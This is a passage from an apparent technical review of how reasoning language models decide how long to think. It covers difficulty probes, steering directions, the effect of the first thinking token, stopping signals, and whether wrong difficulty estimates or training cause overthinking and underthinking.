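Researchers could use such a direction to find out whether higher effort raises a model's internal estimate of a problem's difficulty. The probes of Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues predicted human-rated difficulty about equally well at all three GPT-OSS effort settings, but this was measured by correlation, which doesn't change if every prediction rises by the same amount. To detect such a rise, one could fit a probe at low effort, apply it unchanged at high effort, and check whether it predicts higher difficulty for the same problems.

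### Predictions that separate one direction from several

| Test | One shared direction | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare difficulty and length directions, with long and short chains from the same problems | High cosine | Cosine near 0 |
| Steer towards long thinking and read a difficulty probe | Predicted difficulty rises | Predicted difficulty stays the same |
| Raise the effort setting and read a difficulty probe | Predicted difficulty rises | Predicted difficulty stays the same |
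| Remove question content from a direction for thinking, then steer with it | Weaker effect | Same effect |
| Remove length from a difficulty direction, then steer with it | Length no longer changes | Depends on whether the model uses difficulty to set length |

The studies above don't report results for the first three tests. Sheng and colleagues came closest to the first test when they passed their difficulty direction through a length probe, but that result was nearly guaranteed because the models think longer on harder problems.

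Interpreting a cosine would also require a reference point, because different methods give different vectors for the same property. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* compares three ways of building a direction in activation space: probe weights, a difference in means, and a vector optimised directly to change the output. In the earlier toy example, probe weights of $(1, -1)$ and a mean shift of $(1, 0)$ both described difficulty, with a cosine of 0.71. A cosine of 0.7 between a difficulty probe and a difference in means for length could therefore come from the difference in methods alone. The choice of method also affects steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the difference in means suppressed tool use in Llama-3.1-70B far more strongly than a probe direction for the same property. A fair comparison would build both directions by the same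 method, at the same layer and token.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report a partial result for the fourth test in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied a direction for reflection in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where reflection means the moments when a model stops to check itself or change its approach. The existing method they started from finds this direction by comparing activations at the start of paragraphs that contain words such as "wait" or "verify" with those at the start of other paragraphs. They point out that reflective paragraphs tend to come at harder or more uncertain points, so the direction also picks up the problem's subject and difficulty.

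To remove this content, they ran 100 questions by themselves through the model, found the four directions along which the activations varied most, and deleted those from the reflection direction. Steering away from reflection still worked. With outputs limited to 1,024 tokens, the model solved 18.2% of 500 MATH problems without steering, 42.6% with the original direction and 44.2% with the cleaned one. Much of the gain probably comes from finishing within the token limit, since the unsteered model solved 60.8% with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

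If steering against reflection worked by making the problem look easier, deleting the question's content should have weakened the steering's effect. But the four directions captured only part of that content. A probe identified a question's subject 39% of the time from those directions and 65% of the time from the full activations, with chance at about 14%. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test whether the four directions captured difficulty.

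Their other finding is a reason for caution about any direction built from text that only looks like a certain behaviour. They took 541 places where keywords indicated reflection or a change of approach and had the model generate ten continuations from just before each one. The behaviour never reappeared at 54% of these places, and it reappeared in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 6.7%. Keeping only that 6.7% raised accuracy from 42.6% to 49.6%, so most of the original examples had added more noise than signal.

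The last test in the table needs a control. A difficulty direction with length removed could fail to change thinking length because it is a poor way to steer the model's difficulty estimate. Researchers would have to steer with both the original direction and the one with length removed, at the same layers and strength, and check whether only the original changes thinking length. Both directions would have to be computed from differences in means. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

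## How much of the thinking length is settled after the prompt?

A reasoning model's thinking length varies between runs of the same prompt, and no estimate made at the prompt can predict that variation. Hassid and colleagues ran 20 attempts per question. For each of their four open models from 2025, the longest and shortest attempts at a competition mathematics problem differed by an average of 11,800 to 13,400 tokens. If lengths follow a bell curve, the longest and shortest of 20 attempts lie about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation for a single question is roughly 3,100 to 3,600 tokens, or between a sixth and a third of the average length. It would probably be larger if they had included unfinished attempts.

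### A ceiling for every prompt probe

Let $L$ be the thinking length and $x$ the prompt. Over many questions and runs, the variance of $L$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(L) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[L \mid x])}_{B} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid x)]}_{W}$$

$B$ measures how much the average length varies between questions, and $W$ measures how much length varies between runs of the same question. A probe that reads only the prompt can at best predict each question's average, so its $R^2$ can't exceed $B/(B+W)$ and its correlation can't exceed the square root of that. The table assumes a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens between runs of the same question, and the spreads between questions are invented.

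| Standard deviation between question averages | Highest possible $R^2$ | Highest possible correlation | Same, if each length is an average of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The last column matters for the length probe of Sheng and colleagues, who sampled eight answers per problem. If they fitted the probe to the average length of the eight, a correlation above 0.8 is compatible with length varying as much between runs on the same question as between questions. If they fitted it to single runs, differences between runs on the same question can make up at most 36% of the variance in length.

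The top row applies to tests within a single task, such as those of Xu and colleagues. In these tests, a correlation of 0.4 may be close to the best any prompt probe could achieve.

A high ceiling isn't evidence that the model plans its thinking length, though. If a model always picks its most probable next token, every run of a prompt is identical, so $W$ is zero and the ceiling is 1 even if nothing in the model represents the length in advance.

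### The first thinking token

The first token of the chain of thought is the first random draw after the prompt. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied this token in three R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K, MATH, programming problems and logic questions. Four openings, "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First", began 92% to 97% of the chains on GSM8K and nearly all of them on the other tasks. Chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First", as *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* had found.

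The difference persisted when Liu and colleagues forced every chain to start with a given token. On the logic questions, the 1.5B model averaged 291 tokens after "First" and 1,679 after "Okay". On the programming problems, the averages were 2,910 and 3,717. The researchers stopped counting at 8,192 tokens per chain, so these figures may understate the length of the longer chains.

An opening could lengthen a chain by leading to a wordier first paragraph, which leads to a wordier second one. To test this, Liu and colleagues took chains that had already reached 200 tokens, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. One chain, about a pet shop selling goldfish, began with "Okay, so I need to figure out". With "First" in place of "Okay", the opening no longer made sense, but the model finished in 224 more tokens instead of 659 and reached the same correct answer.

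The table shows the average number of tokens the models wrote after the first 200. The long openings are "Okay" and "Alright", and the short ones are "To" and "First".

| Problems and model | Long opening kept | Long opening replaced by "First" | Short opening kept | Short opening replaced by "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
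| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |
| MATH, Qwen-1.5B | 3,343 | 2,234 | 266 | 2,260 |
| MATH, Qwen-7B | 2,796 | 1,859 | 240 | 1,104 |
| MATH, Llama-8B | 3,101 | 2,339 | 278 | 1,992 |

Replacing one token therefore still changes the remaining length by a large factor, even when the next 199 tokens are identical. The effect fades as the number of identical tokens grows. When researchers replaced the 1.5B model's "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" on GSM8K, the rest of the chain shrank to 17% of its normal length if they kept the next 49 tokens, and to 29% if they kept the next 199. The effect is weaker on programming, where replacing a long opening with a short one removed only 5% to 13% of the remaining tokens.

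The accuracy figures make it unlikely that a nonsensical opening confused the model. On MATH, replacing a long opening with "First" lowered accuracy by about a point or less. Replacing a short opening with "Okay" raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, so at least some of the added thinking was useful.

### How one token keeps its influence

To find where the first token acts later in the chain, Liu and colleagues computed the model's next-token probabilities twice at every position, once with a short opening in place and once with a long one. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

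$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_t^{\text{short}} \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_t^{\text{long}} \,\|\, m_t)$$

$m_t$ is the average of the two sets of probabilities, and $D(p \,\|\, m) = \sum p \log (p/m)$ measures how far $p$ is from $m$. Suppose the model has just worked out an answer. If it continues with "Wait" 60% of the time and "Therefore" 40% of the time after "Okay", but 10% and 90% of the time after "First", $J_t$ is about 0.15. In the middle of a multiplication, where the next digit is the same either way, $J_t$ is close to 0.

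The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence. At those positions the models also paid more attention to the first token. The researchers then blocked attention to the first token wherever $J_t$ exceeded a threshold. On the two mathematics sets, this closed 51% to 96% of the length gap between "First" and "Okay" chains while affecting 0.6% to 23% of positions. Blocking every third position instead closed less of the gap. On programming problems, however, blocking every third position worked better for two of the three models.

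In another test, the researchers left the opening and the attention unchanged, but at the sensitive positions they drew the next token from the probabilities that the other opening would have produced. "First" chains became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and "Okay" chains became 53% to 90% shorter. Part of this result follows from the test's design, since the researchers chose the positions where the two openings disagree most. It still shows that a fairly small number of decisions, such as whether to recheck an answer, can account for most of a chain's length.

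### Does the first token carry an estimate or add chance?

The model computes the probabilities of the possible openings from the last prompt token, so a difficulty estimate could affect those probabilities. The model then samples the opening at random from them.

In an invented example, "Okay" always leads to 1,500 tokens and "First" to 500. An easy prompt gives "Okay" a 30% chance and a hard prompt gives it 90%, so the expected lengths are 800 and 1,400 tokens. Then $B$ is $300^2 = 90{,}000$, and $W$ is the average of $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1{,}000^2$ and $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000^2$, or 150,000. A prediction made from the prompt alone can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.375 and a correlation of at most 0.61, even if it uses the exact odds, because the length depends on which first token is sampled.

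Liu and colleagues found that the mix of openings varied between datasets, so the prompt influences the odds of each opening. It is easy to check whether harder problems within a dataset make "Okay" more likely, because the probability can be read at the last prompt token without generating anything.

The opening can't be the only way the prompt affects thinking length, because length still differs greatly between tasks when the opening is fixed. With "First" forced on every question, the three models averaged 250 to 291 tokens on the logic questions and 1,622 to 2,910 on the programming problems. With "Okay" forced, they averaged 926 to 1,679 on the logic questions and 2,633 to 3,717 on the programming problems. The remaining difference must come from something else in the prompt or from the work itself.

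Steering along the difficulty direction of Sheng and colleagues changes how chains of thought begin as well as how long they are. Forcing the same first token in steered and unsteered runs would show how much of the change in length comes from the different opening rather than from the direction itself.

### From an early signal to the decision to stop

Whatever its source, an early influence has to act on the chance that the next token ends the chain, here called $h_t$. A simplified picture adds up two influences on the odds:

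$$\log \frac{h_t}{1 - h_t} = a(x) + b(s_t)$$

Here $a(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and $b(s_t)$ depends on the state of the work after $t$ tokens. A plan fixed at the prompt would act through $a$, while the model's repeated judgments of whether it has finished would act through $b$.

Sheng and colleagues studied the left-hand side of this equation. In R1-distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, steering towards "easy" raised the score of the end-of-thinking token, and steering towards "hard" lowered it. The score changed far more than those of randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole output. They conclude that the steering direction controls thinking length mainly through the end-of-thinking score.

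Some such change had to appear, since a chain can't get shorter without it. The comparison with other tokens is more informative because it shows that the steering doesn't just shift all scores at once. But it doesn't show whether the steering affects the stopping decision directly or by making the model regard its work as complete.

To test whether the score alone was responsible, Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by a constant $\gamma$ without steering. With $\gamma = 0.8$, three of the five models wrote nearly to the 16,384-token limit, and each of those three got at most 0.15% of the MATH problems right. With $\gamma = 2$, thinking length changed by less than 4% in four models. In the 7B model, it fell from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, while the final answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy dropped from 92% to 56%. The model apparently moved its reasoning into the answer. From these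 erratic results, they infer that the changes in the score result from planning rather than cause it.

That inference is weak, because multiplying a score is a much cruder intervention than steering. Suppose the score of the end-of-thinking token is 25 when the model would normally stop. Multiplying it by 0.8 subtracts 5, which cuts the odds of stopping by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, enough to keep most models writing indefinitely. A fairer test would add a small constant to the score at each step, equal to the average shift that steering causes at that step. If that reproduced the change in length with normal answers, the score would be enough to explain the effect.

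### A region of activations near the end

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* studies the stopping decision by looking at activations when the reasoning is about to end. The researchers asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled) to number their steps with labels such as "Step 1" and to put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the activations just before each label and just before the answer marker. Linear probes could tell these positions apart, and in the distilled model they identified the answer marker with over 99% accuracy from the first layer, compared with 80% in the instruction-tuned model.

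From these activations they built a direction that runs from the middle of the reasoning to its end:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{step } k}\right]$$

They average the difference within each problem, which largely cancels out its topic and difficulty. This doesn't happen with a difficulty direction. On GSM8K, adding $v$ to the instruction-tuned model's activations shortened the reasoning and subtracting it lengthened it, with effects that roughly tracked the strength. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at strengths up to 0.4. Above about 0.8, the extra length came from the model repeating itself in loops.

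The smooth effect at small strengths fits the idea that the model has an internal state for "nearly done" that other signals could influence. The evidence comes from a non-reasoning model writing short solutions with a fixed layout. It is also unclear where the push acted. The method description places it at the token before the answer marker, where it could hardly shorten the solution, but the researchers' overhead estimate assumes a push at every token.

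### Estimating again at every step

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DyCon* that difficulty should not be estimated only once, at the prompt, because it changes as the model works. They had four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, rate the current difficulty after each step of solving the hardest MATH problems, on a scale where 1 meant almost solved and 3 meant that a key insight was missing. The average rating fell over the chain, with some fluctuation. This is unsurprising because the scale, as worded, measures progress more than difficulty.

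Their main method measures current difficulty by the number of tokens left until the end of thinking, instead of using these ratings. They recorded the activations and counted the remaining tokens at each paragraph break in chains of thought from 600 MATH training problems, then fitted a linear model to predict that count from the activations. Difficulty defined this way falls by one with every token written, however the work is going, so the decline isn't itself evidence that the model has updated anything.

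Tu and colleagues used the logarithm of the remaining length as the predictor's target because a few chains are extremely long. The predictor did fairly well on held-out data.

| Model | $R^2$ for the logarithm | $R^2$ for the number of tokens | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,735 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2,043 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1,939 |
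| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.80 | 0.62 | 2,577 |

On the logarithmic scale, the average error is a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8, so when 1,000 tokens remain, the prediction might be 600 or 1,700. Detecting the very end of a chain also improves the score on this scale, because the difference between 10 and 100 remaining tokens counts as much as the difference between 1,000 and 10,000. That may be why the first column is higher than the second for every model.

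These scores can't be compared with the ceiling for prompt probes, since the predictor sees the chain as it grows. A more useful baseline would be an estimate made from the prompt and never updated. If a prompt probe predicts 5,000 tokens and the model has written 3,000, the baseline estimate is that 2,000 remain. Only accuracy beyond this baseline would show that the activations contain information about how the work is going.

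The predictor also generalizes imperfectly to other datasets. When fitted only on MATH, the version for Qwen3-4B-Thinking predicted more thinking for a set of multi-turn instructions than for graduate-level science questions, but the model actually thought far less about the instructions. After Tu and colleagues refitted the predictor on a mixture that included both sets, its average predictions closely matched the true values.

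### Using the running estimate

DyCon uses the estimate to adjust how readily the model writes words such as "wait", which often begin another round of checking. If the score of such a word exceeds the average score of the vocabulary by $m$, and $\hat{d}$ is the estimated difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the method lowers the score by

$$\delta = \begin{cases} (1 - \hat{d})\, m & \text{if } \hat{d} \text{ is below a threshold} \\ (1 - \hat{d})\sqrt{m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

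With $m = 9$, an estimate of 0.2 would lower the word's score by 7.2, which practically rules the word out, and an estimate of 0.8 would lower it by 0.6. This saved 4% to 41% of tokens on mathematics problems in four open models from 2025, with accuracy mostly unchanged or slightly higher.

When Tu and colleagues replaced the running estimate with a constant in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.4% on MATH and from 53.3% to 33.3% on 30 AIME problems. They take this as evidence that the estimate matters. But the constant version also wrote much less (7,738 tokens against 10,906 on AIME), so it suppressed the words more strongly, and a milder constant might have done better. A constant also removes both the differences between problems and the changes within a chain. Giving each problem its own value at the start and keeping it fixed would isolate the benefit of updating the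 estimate.

### Signs that an answer is right

A model that keeps checking whether it has finished needs some estimate of whether its current answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations at intermediate answers, the candidate solutions a model reaches during its chain of thought. The probe identified correct answers with high accuracy, and its scores were well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers it scored at 0.8 were right. It could also predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. Stopping the model once the probe gave an answer a high score cut token use by 24% without reducing performance.

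That saving implies that the models don't fully use the information in their activations. If they stopped as soon as their activations indicated a correct answer, the probe would have cut little. In terms of the equation for $h_t$, the state of the work contains a good reason to stop, but $b(s_t)$ gives it too little weight.

A probe for correctness can also succeed by recognizing easy problems, where most intermediate answers are right. The strongest evidence would therefore come from comparing right and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, the early signals disappeared under this kind of comparison.

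*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* used the activations of an instruction-tuned Llama model to predict whether its final answer would be right. Activations from the first two or three steps gave an AUROC of about 0.63, and those from the last steps gave up to 0.87. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong solutions barely lowered the score of the late activations. On problems from MATH, however, the same predictor dropped to 0.73. The model's activations therefore contain much more information about the outcome at the end than at the start, though some of that information is specific to one kind of problem.

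### A fixed plan, continual updating, or an early accident

If the model fixes a plan for its thinking length when it reads the prompt, that would explain why a probe can predict length before thinking starts, and why steering along a direction taken from the prompt changes length. Such a plan doesn't easily explain why attempts at the same question differ by thousands of tokens, unless it sets only the odds of stopping and the actual length depends on chance.

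Continual updating accounts for that spread, because attempts that take different routes finish at different times. It also fits the long chains that Fan and colleagues found on questions with a missing premise, where the model never reaches an acceptable answer. The DyCon predictor and the correctness probe show that activations during the chain contain the information that updating would need. Neither shows that models use this information to decide when to stop, and the 24% saving suggests that they often don't.

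Replacing the first token "Okay" with "First" after 200 tokens can cut the remaining length by half or more, even though the prompt and the work done so far are unchanged. Neither a plan made at the prompt nor a judgement about how much work remains explains this well, since both should be the same after the swap. The simplest explanation is that the opening sets a brisk or cautious manner of working, which then affects each decision about whether to check again. The manner is chosen by chance, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. All three models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned this association from its chains, and larger models trained directly by reinforcement learning may depend on it less.

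Resampling would show how much of the length is settled at each point in the chain. One could cut a chain after $t$ tokens, let the model continue it 20 times, and measure the variance $W_t$ of the resulting lengths. At $t = 0$ this is the $W$ of the ceiling formula, and on average it cannot rise as $t$ grows. A sharp drop after the first token would mean that the opening settles much of the length, while a slow decline over thousands of tokens would mean that the model settles it as it works. Liu and colleagues already have part of the data, because they drew two new continuations from each unchanged prefix at 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens.

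## Do wrong difficulty estimates cause overthinking and underthinking?

A model that overestimates a problem's difficulty may write thousands of tokens it doesn't need, and one that underestimates it may stop before solving the problem. Reasoning models often overthink, and they seem to underthink at times. But the experiments so far don't show that wrong difficulty estimates are the cause. Much of the evidence fits equally well with models failing to stop once they have an answer, or having learned in training to write at length about everything.

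### How much thinking is excess

Caldarella and colleagues count as excess all thinking after the first step at which a forced answer is right, and call it verbose if the chain still ends right and harmful if it doesn't. Let $A$ be the share of chains that end right and $H$ the share that reach the right answer and then lose it. Someone with the answer key who stopped every chain at its first right answer would score

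$$A_{\text{best}} = A + H$$

The table shows these shares as percentages for two open models from 2025, with the average number of steps in brackets. A step is the text between two line breaks.

| Model and test | No thinking | Full chain ($A$) | Right answer lost ($H$) | Best stop ($A + H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 (125.5) | 22.1 | 77.9 (28.9) |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 (177.1) | 20.3 | 84.7 (30.9) |
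| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 (372.5) | 33.3 | 91.7 (29.9) |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 (514.2) | 33.3 | 72.2 (144.9) |

On GPQA, both models lose a right answer in about a fifth of their chains. The AIME rates are higher but seem to rest on very little data. Every AIME percentage is a multiple of one twelfth for Qwen3 and of one eighteenth for InternS1, so the tests may have covered as few as 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. Verbose overthinking is also common. Among five open vision-language models, the number of steps written after the first right answer ranged from about 5 to at least 15.

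Part of $H$ is probably luck. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a four-option question and makes a fresh guess when forced to answer at each of five points in the chain. At least one guess will be right in $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$ of chains, but the final answer will be right in only 25%. The measure would then count about half the chains as harmful overthinking.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should produce more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. They found the opposite, with rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-form ones. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but the comparison pools different questions, and a longer chain gives the model more chances to reach the right answer and then abandon it.

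The measure also relies on hindsight. A model that is 60% sure of its answer has good reason to check it, even if the check sometimes goes wrong. $H$ therefore measures how much a model could gain if it could judge its answers perfectly, which is more than any model could gain by stopping sensibly.

### Where length changes accuracy

Excess thinking always costs tokens, but it changes accuracy on only some questions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K and MATH question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They called a question hard if the model solved it at most 25% of the time, easy if it solved it more than 75% of the time, and partially solvable otherwise. To compare lengths across questions, they used

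$$z = \frac{L - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $L$ is the length of an answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to the same question. If right answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 400, an answer of 3,000 tokens has $z = 2.5$.

On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked near $z = 0$ and was lower for much shorter and much longer answers. On easy and hard questions, accuracy hardly varied with length. Two small Gemma 4 models and an R1-distilled Llama model showed broadly the same pattern, though less clearly in some cases.

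Some of this pattern follows from the method. A question that the model always gets right has 100% accuracy at every length, and such questions made up 72% to 94% of the easy group. The method also makes right answers cluster around $z = 0$, so accuracy will peak there whenever wrong answers vary more in length than right ones. The finding that hard questions stay hard at every length is more informative, because the method allows long answers to those questions to be right more often.

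Subtracting the easy and hard questions from the totals leaves only 20 to 82 partially solvable questions for each model and dataset, or 2% to 7% of the total. On these benchmarks, even a perfect choice of thinking length would therefore raise accuracy on only a few questions, and most of the benefit would come from saving tokens. Partially solvable questions probably make up a larger share of harder tests.

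### Measuring underthinking

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Yue Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified underthinking, reporting that reasoning models like o1 abandon promising solution paths too early. Underthinking is harder to measure than overthinking. If no part of a chain of thought yields the right answer, Caldarella and colleagues leave the problem's difficulty undefined, because they can't tell whether the model would have succeeded with more thinking.

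The closest later evidence is in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They counted phrases such as "let me try another way" in chains of thought and found them 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong chains as in right ones, across all the models they tested. But this is a raw count, and wrong chains tend to be longer, so they have more room for any phrase. Also, changing approach is a sign of underthinking only if the abandoned approach would have worked.

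Researchers could test this by sampling continuations from the point just before the model changes approach, some freely and others with the switching phrases blocked. If the continuations without those phrases succeeded more often, the model had given up on its original approach too soon.

He and colleagues found that longer answers to hard questions were no more accurate than shorter ones, at least within the range of lengths the models produced on their own. This suggests that underthinking isn't just a matter of writing too little. ThinkEdit showed a different kind of underthinking on simple problems, where R1-distilled models sometimes fail after very short chains of thought.

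### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for thinking that is too long.

| Explanation | Where excess thinking should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is wrong | On problems that the model rates as harder than they are for it | Correcting the estimate |
| The estimate is right but sets effort badly | On problems that the model rates correctly | Changing how the estimate affects length |
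| The model doesn't stop when it has the answer | After the first right answer, whatever the estimate | Acting on signs that the answer is right |
| Training favoured length | On all kinds of problems, including trivial ones | Changing the training reward |

The explanations can overlap. For example, training that favours length could teach a model to keep checking its work, which would look like a failure to stop. Under the first two explanations, a model would underthink because it rates a problem's difficulty too low, or because it rates the difficulty high but still puts in too little effort. A failure to stop can't explain underthinking, but stopping or changing approach too readily could, and so could training that penalizes length.

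### Removing thinking from easy questions

Sheng and colleagues offer the most direct evidence about difficulty estimates. They steered the model towards "easy", which shortened its thinking on the easiest MATH problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without reducing accuracy. This would be expected if the model had overestimated the difficulty of these questions, because lowering its estimate would remove only unneeded tokens.

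But the same would happen if the model rated the questions correctly and rechecked its answers out of habit, because steering towards "easy" also makes the end-of-thinking token more likely. The experiment therefore shows that the models wrote more than they needed, but not whether wrong difficulty estimates were the cause.

To test the estimate itself, researchers would compare, for each problem, the difficulty that a probe reads from the prompt with how much thinking the problem needed and how much the model did. None of the studies discussed so far does this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes thinking that is out of proportion to difficulty, but its account of overthinking mentions no study that makes this comparison.

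The obvious way to run the test would mislead. Let $L$ be the actual thinking length, $k$ the least sufficient thinking and $\hat{d}$ the probe's estimate, all on the same scale. One might correlate the excess, $L - k$, with the error in the estimate, $\hat{d} - k$. But both contain $-k$, so they are correlated even when the estimate has nothing to do with length. If the three quantities are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation is

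$$\frac{\text{Var}(k)}{\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(k)}\,\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(k)}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A better test would fit a regression that includes both:

$$L = a + b\,k + c\,\hat{d} + \varepsilon$$

$c$ measures whether, among problems that need the same amount of thinking, those with higher estimates get longer chains. A positive $c$ would support the wrong-estimate explanation, but errors in $k$ could also make $c$ positive, because $\hat{d}$ would then reflect real difficulty that $k$ failed to capture. Averaging $k$ over several chains would reduce this problem. Caldarella and colleagues found that the ranking of problems by least sufficient thinking is stable when they change the random seed, the wording that forces an answer, or the model that reads off the answer, so $k$ seems reliable enough to use.

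There is some reason to expect that wrong difficulty estimates cause overthinking and underthinking. Probes predict human-rated difficulty better than a model's own success rate. If a model's effort follows the human-like signal, it should overthink problems that students find hard but it can solve easily. The AMC problems that Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues labelled with both measures would be good for testing this.

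### Failing to stop

The evidence that models fail to stop is stronger. A probe can detect many correct answers partway through a chain of thought, and stopping when it does saves tokens without hurting accuracy. Hu and colleagues also describe models that discard a correct answer they were given and resume thinking, and models that keep thinking after being told to answer directly. A wrong difficulty estimate wouldn't easily explain why a model sets aside a solution it already has.

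Their survey mentions another cause that could act early. One 2025 study found that overthinking often starts when a model's first intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. A probe on the prompt might detect that first answer or predict the conflict, and a researcher could mistake that signal for a difficulty estimate.

Caldarella and colleagues stopped vision-language models' reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps. With that threshold set at five steps, average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 steps and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, so roughly half of the thinking had added only about 2 points of accuracy. However, harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and they conclude that shortening chains doesn't make them more stable.

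That rise is larger than the definitions allow, if the figures describe the same chains. Without the rule, 66.5% of chains end with the right answer and 10.1% reach it but end wrong, so 76.6% reach it at some point. A shortened chain can't reach an answer that the full chain never reached, so if 64.3% end right with the rule, at most 12.3% can have reached the right answer and ended wrong.

Another of their comparisons, however, suggests that shorter thinking may reduce harmful overthinking. DualMind-VLM, trained to choose between fast and slow answers, wrote 11.2 steps on average, while VL-Rethinker, trained to think more, wrote 23.4. Their accuracy was about the same, but the harmful rate was 8.6% for DualMind-VLM and 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. The two models also differ in ways other than length, which could account for some of this gap.

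Lee and colleagues look only at answers the model states in its own chain, which makes lucky guesses less likely than with forced answers. They also train against the failure with a method called DASH, which splits each chain at its stated answers, reinforces stretches that end in a right answer and penalizes those that end in a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy across four mathematics tests for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

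| Training method | Without DASH | With DASH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.95% | 57.48% |
| DR-GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias related to length | 58.13% | 59.45% |

A separate bonus for short right answers did not improve accuracy (56.88%). The gains from DASH are small and uneven, and adding it to DR-GRPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%. If models could reliably solve problems but often lost the right answer by thinking longer, as an $H$ of 20% or more suggests, training against this would probably help more. The models and tests differ, but the small gains suggest that a good part of $H$ comes from luck or hindsight.

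### Length learned in training

Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers to easy questions even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. They trained one version using GRPO with a reward only for correct answers, and another using CODA, their method for matching length to difficulty. The table shows average tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in brackets.

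| Test | Before training | Reward for right answers only | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) | 239 (81.9%) | 812 (92.9%) | 203 (92.9%) |
| GSM8K | 304 (81.6%) | 825 (92.5%) | 311 (92.5%) |
| Common-sense questions | 252 (74.6%) | 571 (79.8%) | 139 (79.9%) |
| MATH | 851 (67.3%) | 2,270 (87.8%) | 1,700 (87.6%) |
| AIME 2025 | 1,783 (9.6%) | 7,389 (22.1%) | 7,275 (22.9%) |

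Training on right answers alone made responses 2.3 to 4.1 times as long on every test, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. On the three easiest tests, CODA reached the same accuracy with about a quarter to two fifths of the tokens, so the extra length did not improve accuracy there. This is what the training explanation predicts. Longer work helps on competition problems, and the model seems to have learned to work at length on arithmetic too.

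Rewarding or penalizing length doesn't have simple effects, though. He et al. trained Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, plus or minus a term proportional to length. When they penalized length, Qwen3-4B first wrote less and later more, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. When they rewarded length, the later increase came with more repetition rather than deeper reasoning. Similarly, when Wu et al. gave a length bonus to wrong answers as well as right ones, outputs got much longer but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not improve.

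### Training models to match effort to difficulty

CODA estimates difficulty from the share $s$ of right answers among 16 attempts at a question. With the settings that Wu and colleagues used, the reward for a right answer is

$$r = 1 + 0.2\,(w_{\text{hard}} - w_{\text{easy}})\,\ell$$

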